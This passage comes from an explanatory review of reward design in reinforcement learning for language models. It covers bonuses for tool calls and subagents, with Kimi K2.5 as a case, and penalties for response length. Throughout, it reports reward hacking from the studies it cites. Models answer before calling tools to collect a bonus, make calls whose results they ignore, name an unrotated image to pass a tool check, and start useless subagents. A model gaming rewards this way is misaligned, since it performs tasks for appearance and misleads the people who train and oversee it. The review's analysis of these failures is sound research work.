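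The bonus made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool more often on both kinds of question, so helpful and harmful calls both increased. The chance that a call would turn a wrong answer into a right one improved only modestly. This is unsurprising given the reward formula. If every response to an easy question is correct, their rewards differ only by the bonus, so GRPO favours the responses that called the tool, just as it favours longer ones under a length bonus. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had been trained with the tool before the study, behaved much the same with or without the bonus.

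Too few calls had been a problem. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed both before and after training without the bonus, and on 271 of them it had not called the tool. In a sample of 100 of those, they judged that it should have called the tool in 82. But a bonus for calling doesn't teach a model which area to crop. On the 99 questions where Qwen2.5-VL did call the tool, it cropped the wrong area 52 times, and 37 times it cropped the right area and still answered wrongly.

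In a June 2026 study, Kim and colleagues pushed tool use much further. With DeepEyes's bonus, the share of responses that used the zoom tool rose from about 20% to 100%. Accuracy reached 59.9%, only 0.7 points higher than without the bonus, a difference that could easily be variation between training runs. On a separate test of depth perception, accuracy was 77.6% before training, 76.7% after training without the bonus, and 74.5% after training with it. They report the same trend for Pixel Reasoner's reward.

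The model trained with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question, but the extra crops added little because crops for the same question overlapped as much as before. Kim and colleagues got a better result by rewarding entropy, which had failed in the experiments by Qu and colleagues. They applied the reward only when entropy fell below a target, because a fixed weight had either done nothing or produced garbled text. Accuracy peaked at 62.9%, although only 3% of responses used the tool by the end. When they banned the tool but kept the entropy reward, accuracy was 57.8%. Access to the tool during training therefore seems to have mattered more than how often the finished model used it.

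Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model trained with a bonus like DeepEyes's often wrote its answer before calling the tools, so it received the bonus without using their output. The bonus applies only once per response, which limits the number of unnecessary calls. DeepEyes averaged 1.0 call per question in their comparison, far fewer than the chemistry model whose reward increased with each additional match.

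### A reward that taught a model to use no tools

A charge for extra calls can cause the opposite failure. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that the developer ScienceOne AI trained to answer scientific questions, partly by writing code that crops or enhances images. The original reward, as the company reported in April 2026, was:

reward = 0.5 × correct + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × efficiency

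The efficiency score was 1 for zero calls or one call and fell with each further call. A judge model scored consistency by checking whether the reasoning supported the answer and, if the response used a crop of the image, whether the crop contained the necessary information. A response with no calls therefore got full marks for efficiency and had one fewer check to pass, and the model learned never to call a tool.

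ScienceOne AI then set efficiency to 0 for zero calls, halved its weight, and gave the other 0.1 to any response that used a tool. The table shows what a correct answer earns under each formula if its reasoning passes the judge's check:

| Tool use in a correct answer | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One call, useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |

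The revision ended the collapse, but the model now gets a slightly higher reward for calling a tool to crop the image, even when it can answer the question at a glance. The bonus can't make up for a wrong answer, because a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to zero.

### Paying for tools first and answers later

A bonus meant to get a model to try a tool can end once the model knows how to use the tool. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way, with tools that zoom, rotate, flip and draw on images. For the first 200 steps, they rewarded the model for using the tools correctly, whether or not it solved the original task. For the next 200, they rewarded correct answers and well-formed output, and the model was free to use tools or not.

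In the first stage, Dong and colleagues scored each tool call by how close it came to the correct result. They could do this because they knew which region each question was about, how far they had rotated each image, and where a line or point belonged on a chart. Half of the tool reward depended on the best call anywhere in the response. On its own, this half would have the same weakness as the recall reward in the chemistry experiment, because another attempt could raise the best score but never lower it. The other half depended on the image that the model named as its result, so the model also had to recognise which call had worked.

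They compared this curriculum with training in a single stage. The last column averages their results on eleven tests.

| Training reward | Rotated documents | Shrunken infographics | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.2 | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Correct answers | 62.6 | 60.2 | 64.3 |
| Correct answers, plus a bonus for using a tool | 71.1 | 62.5 | 63.4 |
| Correct answers and accurate tool use together | 58.1 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
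| Accurate tool use first, then correct answers | 77.3 | 71.0 | 67.8 |

The order of the rewards made a large difference. When the model received both rewards at once, it did worse on average than with no tool reward, and Dong and colleagues say it often fell back on reasoning in text. But two-thirds of the curriculum's advantage over rewarding only correct answers comes from the two tests shown separately, which Dong and colleagues made by rotating, flipping or shrinking images. On the other nine tests, the average advantage was 1.4 points. The model may also have had more training under the curriculum, since each stage ran for 200 steps.

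The model still found a shortcut in the first stage when some training images were already upright. It often named the original image as its result, even when that image was rotated. It averaged 7.0 calls on rotated documents and scored 67.1. After Dong and colleagues removed the upright images, it averaged 4.3 calls and scored 79.4.

Tool use increased during the second stage, even though it no longer earned a bonus. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an outcome reward reduced tool use in a model that also knew how to use its tool. The questions may explain the difference, since turning a sideways document upright helps a model a lot, whereas a model can often judge the layout of a scene from the whole picture.

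R1-Searcher, an earlier agent that answers questions by searching the web, also went through two stages of reinforcement learning. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) credit the two-stage training with substantially improving the agent's ability to search on its own, but they did not test the stages separately.

### Rewarding useful calls

A more direct approach is to check whether each call was necessary. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, first showed that models can learn to make unnecessary calls even without a reward for making them. They trained a model on 500 factual questions, which usually needed a web search, and 500 maths problems, which didn't. Every factual question carried a meaningless label that looked like a reference to a web index. When they attached the label to grade-school maths problems, the model's search rate rose from 0.9% to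 40.1%. An outcome reward did not prevent this, because a model can ignore a pointless search and still answer correctly.

Yang and colleagues then had a second model, GPT-5 Nano, judge every call:

reward = correct − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

With this reward, the model searched on 0.2% of the maths problems, whether or not they had the label. Its accuracy on the labelled problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

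The judge's job was easy here because web searches seldom help with school arithmetic. Its mistakes would matter more on other tasks. Two calls marked as unnecessary cancel out a correct answer, so if the judge wrongly objects to a certain kind of call 20% of the time, that call is worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The judge also had to decide whether a competent model could manage without the tool, but a weaker model may need a search that a competent one does not.

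Even a necessary search is wasted if the model ignores what it finds. Ma, Huang and colleagues call this tool-call hacking. The model makes well-formed calls and earns a high reward, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the results. Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, requires the model to state after every search whether the results were helpful and, if so, to cite the passages it relied on. The reward has three equally weighted parts:

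- The first is for valid citations. The cited passages must exist, and the model must cite something if and only if it called the results helpful.
- The second tests whether the model's verdict depends on the evidence. If the model said "yes", the software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. If that probability drops from 90% to 20%, the reward is 0.7. If the model said "no", the software inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise instead.
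- The third is for the answer. Early in training it depends mostly on whether the cited passages support the answer, and as accuracy improves it depends more on whether the answer is correct.

Ma, Huang and colleagues compared Proof-of-Use with DeepResearcher, an earlier search agent that they retrained with the same tools and a reward for format and correct answers. Across seven sets of questions, Proof-of-Use averaged 67.4% and DeepResearcher 60.2% when a language model scored the answers. The gap was smaller when the score was word overlap with the reference answers, at 57.2% against 52.6%. The Proof-of-Use model had first been trained to imitate examples from GPT-5, but imitation alone averaged 41.9% under the language model's scoring. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered accuracy on a set of biomedical questions by 1.7 points for Proof-of-Use and by 7.1 points for the version of DeepResearcher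 trained with its original tools.

The evidence test measures how the model's verdict on the passages changes, not how its answer changes. A model could therefore learn to recognise relevant passages, cite them, and still answer from memory. If its memory matched the passages, it would earn the full reward for a search it didn't need.

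## Kimi K2.5 and the bonus for starting subagents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains how Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, rewarded a model for starting subagents. Such a reward is risky because a subagent may take a hundred steps before it reports back, while a web search or an image crop takes one. A model that learns to start subagents needlessly can therefore waste far more steps than one that crops the same picture twice.

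Moonshot designed its Agent Swarm system mainly for speed. An agent that searches the web one step at a time takes longer as the task grows, and it may fill its context window before it finishes. In Agent Swarm, a main agent creates subagents by writing instructions for them, then assigns them tasks. The subagents work at the same time, each with its own context window, and return only their results. Kimi's launch announcement gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls.

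Moonshot trained only the main agent. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, and Moonshot treated their reports as outside information during training, like search results. This avoided the problem of assigning credit to each subagent, since the team's final answer can be right even if one report was bad, or wrong even if several were good. Moonshot also expected this to make training more stable.

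### The three-part reward

The main agent's reward was:

reward = success + λ₁ × started + λ₂ × finished

"Success" scores the result of the whole task. "Started" rewards the main agent for starting subagents, and "finished" is the rate at which subagents complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the sizes of the two bonuses.

Moonshot uses the bonus for starting subagents to try to prevent what it calls serial collapse, in which the main agent does everything alone. As with tool calls, an outcome reward can discourage delegation before the agent has learned to delegate well.

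The bonus for finished subtasks is meant to prevent spurious parallelism, in which the main agent starts many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task, just to collect the bonus for starting them. But neither bonus depends on whether a subtask was worth doing, so a main agent could give twenty subagents trivial subtasks and collect both.

*E³-Orch* (2026) and *COLLATOR* (2026) avoid this incentive by rewarding lower resource use. Like Kimi K2.5, *E³-Orch* trains only the main agent, but it penalizes that agent for the resources the team uses. *COLLATOR* gives a bonus that shrinks as the subagents use more tokens.

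*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) reports a direct test of a delegation bonus. When the bonus depended on the number of subagents that succeeded, the model started many of them on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and the number of subagents and the time per training step rose uncontrollably. The paper compares this with a bonus for the success rate, which gives the model much less reason to add subagents. If four out of five subagents have succeeded, a sixth that succeeds at a trivial subtask raises the count from 4 to 5 but the rate only from 80% to 83%. Moonshot's second bonus is also a rate, but its first bonus still rewards starting subagents.

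Moonshot reduced both weights to zero over the course of training, so by the end it rewarded only success. Dong and colleagues similarly ended their reward for accurate tool use halfway through.

The bonuses could fade gradually because Moonshot's algorithm, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. With that division, even a tiny bonus would keep its full influence whenever all the attempts at a task otherwise scored the same.

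### Counting critical steps

Moonshot also changed how it measured the length of an attempt. It divided each attempt into stages, in which the main agent either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents and waits for them. The count is:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

A stage without subagents adds only the main agent's steps to the count. Moonshot used this count, instead of the total number of steps, to limit attempts in training and evaluation.

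Suppose a task requires checking 12 websites, at five steps each, and one more step to write the answer. Starting a group of subagents takes the main agent one step. These invented plans all produce the same answer:

| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent works alone | 61 | 61 |
| 4 subagents check 3 websites each | 1 + 15 + 1 = 17 | 62 |
| 1 subagent checks 9 websites, 3 others check 1 each | 1 + 45 + 1 = 47 | 62 |
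| Even split, plus 16 useless subagents in the same group, 10 steps each | 1 + 15 + 1 = 17 | 222 |
| Even split, then 16 useless subagents in a second group, 10 steps each | 17 + 1 + 10 = 28 | 223 |

With a limit of 40 critical steps, the main agent can't finish alone or with the uneven split, so it has to divide the work fairly evenly. Useless subagents don't help it do that, and they use up part of the limit if it waits for them separately.

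However, useless subagents don't add critical steps if they run alongside a longer useful one. In the fourth plan, the total work more than triples but the critical steps stay at 17. Counting critical steps therefore removes any gain from useless parallel work but doesn't always penalise it, and the three-part reward doesn't penalise total work either. Reducing the starting bonus to zero removes the reason to create such subagents.

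Moonshot also chose training tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources or reading very long documents. The prompts did not tell the model to use subagents.

### Moonshot's results

Moonshot compared K2.5 working alone with K2.5 directing subagents on three tests. BrowseComp requires locating facts that are hard to find on the web, WideSearch requires collecting many pieces of information, and the third test is Moonshot's own.

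| Test | Alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| In-house test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp overstates the advantage of using subagents, because the single agent automatically failed any question on which it overran its context window. When the software instead discarded the history each time it grew too long, a much simpler fix than adding subagents, the single agent scored 74.9% and recovered 14.3 of the 17.8 points.

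On WideSearch, the team of agents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. Kimi's announcement describes this range as a reduction in critical steps. Fewer critical steps reduce the time by the same factor only if steps take similar amounts of time and enough computers are available to run the subagents at once.

Moonshot did not publish runs with each reward term removed, the sizes of the bonuses, the schedule for reducing them, or the number of tokens the team used. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) concludes that nobody could reproduce the training from what the company has disclosed.

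It is unclear exactly what the first bonus rewards. The technical report describes a reward for creating subagents, Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* help page refers to "true parallelism achieved", and Zhang interprets it as a reward for being faster than a single agent. The difference matters because a model could earn the bonus with useless subagents if it rewards creating them, but not if it rewards real speed.

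During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. The cause could have been the bonuses, the limit on critical steps or the choice of tasks, and only runs without the bonuses could separate these explanations.

An outside test suggests that the finished model starts more subagents than is useful. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had ten models direct teams of subagents on eight kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but ranked ninth in average accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running a moderate number. Unlike in Moonshot's set-up, though, the main agent could not use tools itself, and the subagents ran on a shared pool of other models.

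Moonshot has since expanded the system. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* help page gives a maximum of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, and names the same training method.

### What subagents buy in coding

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (November 2026), Lyu, Yin and Zhang measured the benefits and drawbacks of subagents in products that programmers already use. They asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build whole programs, and scored each program by the share of hidden tests it passed. They compared a single agent working alone with a main agent that was allowed to start subagents, which it did in every run.

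They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two collections, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. NL2Repo provides a written description of a Python library. ProgramBench also provides a working copy of the program to rebuild, which the agent can run to compare results.

| Tasks and model | Alone | With subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times as much |
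| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

Subagents added about 1 to 5 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better. Subagents didn't reliably save time either, since GPT-5.6 Sol took about 40 minutes on ProgramBench with or without them.

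The gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one program, on which the single agent scored 13.0% and the team scored 87.7%.

On ProgramBench, subagents helped more with hard tasks. When Lyu and colleagues tested 16 of these separately, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points, from 56.4%, at nearly four times the cost. To find out why, they read 17 single-agent runs. In every one, the agent had stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed.

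They gave the single agent a short instruction, which they call the probe sentence, to try out the original program's commands and options before writing any code, and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing. This raised the average score by 6.7 points, about three-quarters of the gain from subagents, and cost only 50% more. On one program, a database tool called atlas, the single agent's score rose from 47% to 75%, compared with 77% for the team.

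The instruction's median gain was 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents, so a few large improvements account for much of its average gain. It also depends on having a working program to check against, which most software projects lack. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, telling the agent to check every example in the description lowered the agent's score.

Both gains shrank with newer models:

| Model | Alone, on hard tasks | Gain from subagents (points) | Gain from the instruction (points) |
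|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 | −1.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol worked alone for 67 minutes on average before stopping, and GPT-5.6 Sol worked for 32. GPT-5.6 Sol's subagents seem to have partly made up for its tendency to stop too early, which GPT-6.1 Sol has mostly lost.

Subagents also benefit from starting with an empty conversation, and a single agent can get the same benefit. On three long tasks, Lyu and colleagues compared an agent that continued an old session with one that started a new session from the same code. The new session made faster progress in the first hour in every comparison. This fits the BrowseComp result, where clearing the history recovered most of the gain from subagents.

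On one of these tasks, a program for comparing files, the team still scored higher than the single agent at equal cost. This may be because the team had divided its code into modules, while the single agent had put nearly everything in one file.

Lyu and colleagues showed that the number of subagents is a poor measure of useful work in coding, where an extra check by one agent can help more than several extra agents. They tested deployed agents and trained no models, so their results don't show whether Moonshot's bonus improved training.

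### Training a team on outcomes alone

A second study from November 2026, *From Delegation to Coordination*, comes closer to testing whether the bonus is necessary. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a team to answer research questions with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct, with no bonus for starting subagents, finishing subtasks or saving time.

Unlike Moonshot, they trained the main agent and the subagents together. Normally, every subagent would share the team's advantage, so a misleading report would earn credit whenever the team got the answer right anyway. To prevent this, they had a second model label each report as helpful, harmful or neutral. Training never discouraged the behaviour behind a helpful report or encouraged the behaviour behind a harmful one. Neutral reports received the team's advantage unchanged.

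Wu and colleagues compared this method, LEAD-RL, with two simpler ones on BrowseComp. All three started from a model that had already learned to delegate by imitating examples. The last column divides total steps by critical steps, so a value of 1 means no parallel work.

| Training | Accuracy | Critical steps per question | Total steps / critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 |
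| Main agent only, outcome reward | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 |
| Whole team, shared credit | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 |
| Whole team, LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 |

The run that trained only the main agent most closely matches Moonshot's method without the bonuses. Its accuracy fell by about 2 points, but it did not show serial collapse, and its share of parallel work rose slightly. LEAD-RL did better on accuracy and critical steps, although its accuracy was only 1 point above the starting model's, a difference that could be variation between runs. Its large reduction in critical steps is stronger evidence that a team can learn to work efficiently without a bonus for delegating.

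These runs don't show that an outcome reward can teach delegation to a model that rarely attempts it, which is the problem Moonshot's bonus was meant to solve. The model here had already learned to delegate by imitation. Before any of this training, it scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with subagents. Imitation raised the score with subagents to 72.5%, which was nearly all of the improvement. A fair test of the bonus would start from a model without this imitation training and train it with and without the bonus.

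Even with an outcome reward, the team's critical steps in LEAD-RL began to rise faster after about 50 training updates, with no lasting increase in correct answers.

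## Charging models for length

Like a length bonus, a length penalty depends on how much a model writes, but it lowers the reward instead of raising it. In the earlier worked example, it reduced accuracy as much as a bonus of the same size. A similar penalty for extra tool calls taught S1-VL to call no tools. Liu, Cao and colleagues derived a rule under which any fixed penalty per token makes a model stop before its accuracy peaks.

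Developers penalise long reasoning because it is slow and expensive, and much of it is redundant. The difficulty is doing this without teaching the model to give up.

### How subtraction can favour a wrong answer

The simplest penalty subtracts a charge for length:

reward = correct − c × L

"Correct" is again 1 or 0, L is the length in thousands of tokens, and c is the charge. Suppose c is 0.1 and a model writes these four invented responses to one question:

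| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 0.6 | +0.8 |
| Right, 14,000 tokens | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Wrong, 9,000 tokens | −0.9 | −0.7 |

The short wrong answer scores higher than the long right one, so it gets a positive advantage and the right answer gets a negative one. Training then makes the wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely. Under this length penalty, a right answer scores lower than any wrong answer that is more than 10,000 tokens shorter.

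A charge of 0.01 would correct the ranking here, but it wouldn't help on a question where every response is wrong. The rewards then differ only because of length, so GRPO favours the shortest response as strongly with a small charge as with a large one.

Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, report that in their preliminary experiments, length-based rewards gave some right answers negative advantages and some wrong ones positive advantages. They then corrected the signs so that all right answers and no wrong ones had positive advantages. They also weakened the update on text written after a response first reached the right answer. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 52.7%, while its token use fell from 10,670 to 6,580. The same model reached 55.0% when trained with GRPO and no length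 penalty, so shortening the reasoning still sacrificed some accuracy.

### Cut-offs and relative penalties

A hard cut-off gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and the response is within a token limit, and 0 otherwise, so a right answer that runs over the limit scores the same as a wrong one.

Moonshot's earlier model Kimi k1.5 used a penalty that compares each response with the others to the same question:

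s = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

reward for a right answer = 1 + w × s

reward for a wrong answer = w × min(0, s)

The score s runs from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest, and w is a weight. Even with w at 1, a right answer gets a reward of at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0, so the ranking error in the table can't occur.

The penalty can still make accuracy collapse if it is applied too early. Moonshot added it only late in training, but Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied it from the start in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*. In three maths set-ups, responses shrank to 8 or 9 tokens and accuracy fell to about zero. On logic puzzles, accuracy was 9%, compared with 79% without the penalty. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the responses. Another possible explanation is that a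 model early in training fails many questions, and when all its answers to a question are wrong, the formula still favours the shortest, which scores 0, over the longest, which scores −0.5w.

Their remedy applies the length score only to right answers. It also gives the same length score to all right answers whose length is within a set margin of the shortest one, and it switches the penalty off whenever accuracy drops too far below its best level so far. With these changes, accuracy on the logic puzzles rose to 93%, and the final responses averaged 535 tokens instead of 2,632.

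*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), by Arora and Zanette, also charges only right answers:

reward = correct × (1 − α × σ((length − mean)/standard deviation))

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the right answers to the same question, α sets the size of the penalty, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. On the training questions, the penalty cut token use by up to half while accuracy stayed at its starting level. Smaller values of α saved fewer tokens and raised accuracy.

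Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences in length on easy questions, where right answers tend to have similar lengths. Two right answers of 300 and 302 tokens are each one standard deviation from their mean, and so are two of 4,000 and 14,000 tokens. The formula therefore penalizes 2 extra tokens as much as 10,000.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way for 800 steps. With α at 0.2, the model scored 60.5% on MATH-500 using 1,265 tokens per response, while plain GRPO scored 87.2% using 5,788. The penalty removed reasoning mostly on these easier problems, where there were fewer tokens to save, and the model still wrote more than 10,000 tokens on the much harder AIME 2024.

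### Multiplying the reward

Li and colleagues propose GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), which multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

reward = original reward × 1/(1 + α × length/average length)

The average covers all responses to the question. For maths, α was 0.33. The four invented responses average 7,000 tokens. With a cut-off of 4,000 tokens, a w of 1, and Arora and Zanette's α set to 0.2, they earn the following under each design.

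| Response | Subtraction | Cut-off | Kimi k1.5 | Arora and Zanette | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 0.60 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Right, 14,000 tokens | −0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 9,000 tokens | −0.90 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |

GR3 gives a wrong answer zero reward at any length, so a model can't gain by making its wrong answers shorter. Both right answers have positive advantages, +0.48 for the shorter one and +0.24 for the longer one.

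With right-or-wrong rewards, multiplying is another way to penalize only right answers for length, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It matters more when scores are continuous, such as those from a reward model, because no clear line separates the responses to penalize from the rest. Multiplying makes the penalty small for poor responses and larger for good ones. If α is large, though, a short mediocre response can still beat a slightly better long one.

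GR3 can also discourage right answers when nearly every response is right. If 15 out of 16 are right, the longest right answer scores below the average of the right ones, and its advantage can turn negative however small α is. This does little harm on a question the model already answers reliably. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every response earns full marks, and they choose α so that a top-scoring response of average length almost always has an advantage of at least zero.

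Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.4% on AIME 2024 using 13,213 tokens. GRPO raised the score to 57.1% with 11,079 tokens, and GR3 raised it to 60.1% with 7,923. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GR3 cut token use by about a third but scored 41.6%, compared with 42.4% for GRPO.

The chat experiments used a reward model to train Qwen3-8B. Singhal and colleagues had found that much of the reward in this setting came from length. GRPO raised the score on one test from 77.2 to 90.6, but doubled the average reply from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR3 scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens.

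### Target lengths

A single penalty imposes one trade-off on every user. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead put a target in the prompt, such as an instruction to think for 2,000 tokens, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to meet it:

reward = correct − 0.0003 × |target − length|

They drew the targets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens. A second stage of training taught the model to treat the number as a maximum:

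reward = correct × clip(α × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. A right answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a longer one earns gradually less. A wrong answer earns nothing. The second formula multiplies, as GR3 does, while the first subtracts.

Responses from the first model, L1-Exact, averaged within about 3% of the target length on maths questions, but missed it by 20% to 40% on other subjects. Individual responses can miss by more, because those that are too long and too short partly cancel out in these averages.

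L1-Exact scored about 1 percentage point lower than the same model trained without targets. The second version, L1-Max, matched that model and often used up to half as many tokens as L1-Exact. With about 720 tokens per response, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four maths tests, while an ordinary model of the same size averaged 41.0% with 752. *L1* also compares this approach with a method that cuts the reasoning off at the limit. At targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher, having learned to plan for a short response.

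The Korean company Naver trained its own model with both rewards. According to *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), it used the first for about 300 steps and the second for about 100, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

The method worked less well for Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) in *INTELLECT-2*. Their company, Prime Intellect, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on volunteers' computers around the world. They used L1's first formula with the same penalty of 0.0003 per token but longer targets, from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. The model improved slightly at maths and programming but did not learn to keep to its target before training ended.

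With longer responses, the formula can also score a wrong answer above a right one. If the target is 2,000 tokens, a right answer of 6,000 scores −0.2 and a wrong one of exactly 2,000 scores 0. The penalty exceeds the reward for a right answer whenever a response misses its target by more than 3,333 tokens. This could seldom happen in L1's training, since responses had a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that a larger penalty might have taught the model to meet its targets, but it would also make such reversals more common.

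### Why accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Nohara and colleagues compared many strengths of length control and investigated why accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate length. They sampled up to 64 responses to each problem, then measured how often the most common answer was right and what share of responses gave a different one.

Models with very short responses mostly failed because they reasoned too little. Their answers varied from one response to the next, and the most common answer was often wrong. With longer responses, the most common answer was right more often, but at the longest lengths individual answers also varied more. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over dozens of mistakes, the most common answer across many responses will usually be right, but a single response will usually be wrong.

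Two simpler explanations don't fit the results. Doubling the response limit from about 32,000 to 64,000 tokens left the pattern unchanged, so long responses weren't failing just because they ran out of room. The strongly penalised models also did worse when every model received the same computing time, even though their shorter responses allowed more training steps. The pattern appeared on programming tests as well as in mathematics.

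AIME 2025, the hardest of the four maths tests, was an exception for two of the three models. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 13.3% to 21.5% as responses lengthened, with no peak in the range tested. Nohara and colleagues think even the longest responses may have been too short for those problems. A penalty tuned on easier questions could therefore make a model stop too early on the hardest ones.

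### Whether the penalty or the training method is at fault

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that accuracy losses come from poor optimisation, not the length penalty itself. They used a hard cut-off at 4,000 tokens. At the start of training, all 16 responses to nearly half the questions scored zero, mainly because they were too long, so the model learned mostly from questions it could already answer briefly.

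They changed GRPO in three ways. They divided advantages by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch of questions, discarded questions whose responses all scored the same, and raised the limit on how much a token's probability can increase in one update. The old limit had often blocked updates to words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to start a new line of reasoning.

With plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as responses shortened. With the first change alone, it began to recover after about 100 steps and finished about 3 percentage points higher at a similar length. With all three changes, a 7-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, or 69%, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five maths tests. Other penalties used with the same recipe, including L1-Max, each gave a different trade-off between length and accuracy, but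 none was clearly better than the cut-off.

These results are good evidence that the training method matters, but they don't show that the length penalty doesn't reduce accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues compare their trained model mainly with the starting model, not with one trained the same way without a length limit. Further training can improve a model by itself, as GRPO did for the same starting model in Li and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues also tested the released DLER model and found that accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 52.4% to 49.5%, whereas Liu, Dong and colleagues had measured a gain from 55.4% to 55.6%.

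The recipe worked less well on a stronger 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Responses shortened by more than half, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues blame the public training data, which may have been too easy for that model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest changes from training, scaled down, to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7%, and its responses were 46% shorter than the original's.

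Shorter responses also make it faster to try a problem many times. The 7-billion-parameter DLER model could write 256 responses to an AIME problem in parallel in 85 seconds, while the original model took 93 seconds to write one. At least one of the 256 responses was correct on 83% of the problems, although a user would still need a way to identify the correct one.

### Which questions and failures to train on

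*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 by a group at Tencent and the University of Hong Kong, is a larger study of the hard cut-off. The group used about 200,000 GPU hours, mostly to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a target of 4,000 tokens. In the first stage of training, average length fell from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000. In the second, accuracy recovered while length stayed roughly constant, so a developer who stopped after the first stage would see the loss of accuracy but not the recovery.

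The model's reasoning collapsed when it was trained only on questions it solved at most half the time. The researchers attribute this to the scarcity of rewarded responses, which led the model to learn brevity for its own sake. Training only on easier questions was stable and worked about as well on AIME 2025 as training on the full set.

They also tested training that ignores some failures instead of scoring them zero. When it ignored all wrong answers, it discouraged only long right answers, and the model shortened its responses by no longer reasoning. When it ignored every response over the limit, after about 200 steps the model began writing overlong responses that were nearly always wrong. Nohara and colleagues had a similar failure with a method that samples 16 responses and trains on only the 8 shortest. Responses grew longer, possibly because training never penalized long wrong answers.

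The best trade-off came from stopping every training response at the target length. Wu, Xu and colleagues then applied this approach, with some adjustments, to six Qwen3 models and tested them on AIME 2025:

| Model | Average accuracy, before and after | Problems solved at least once in 8 attempts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
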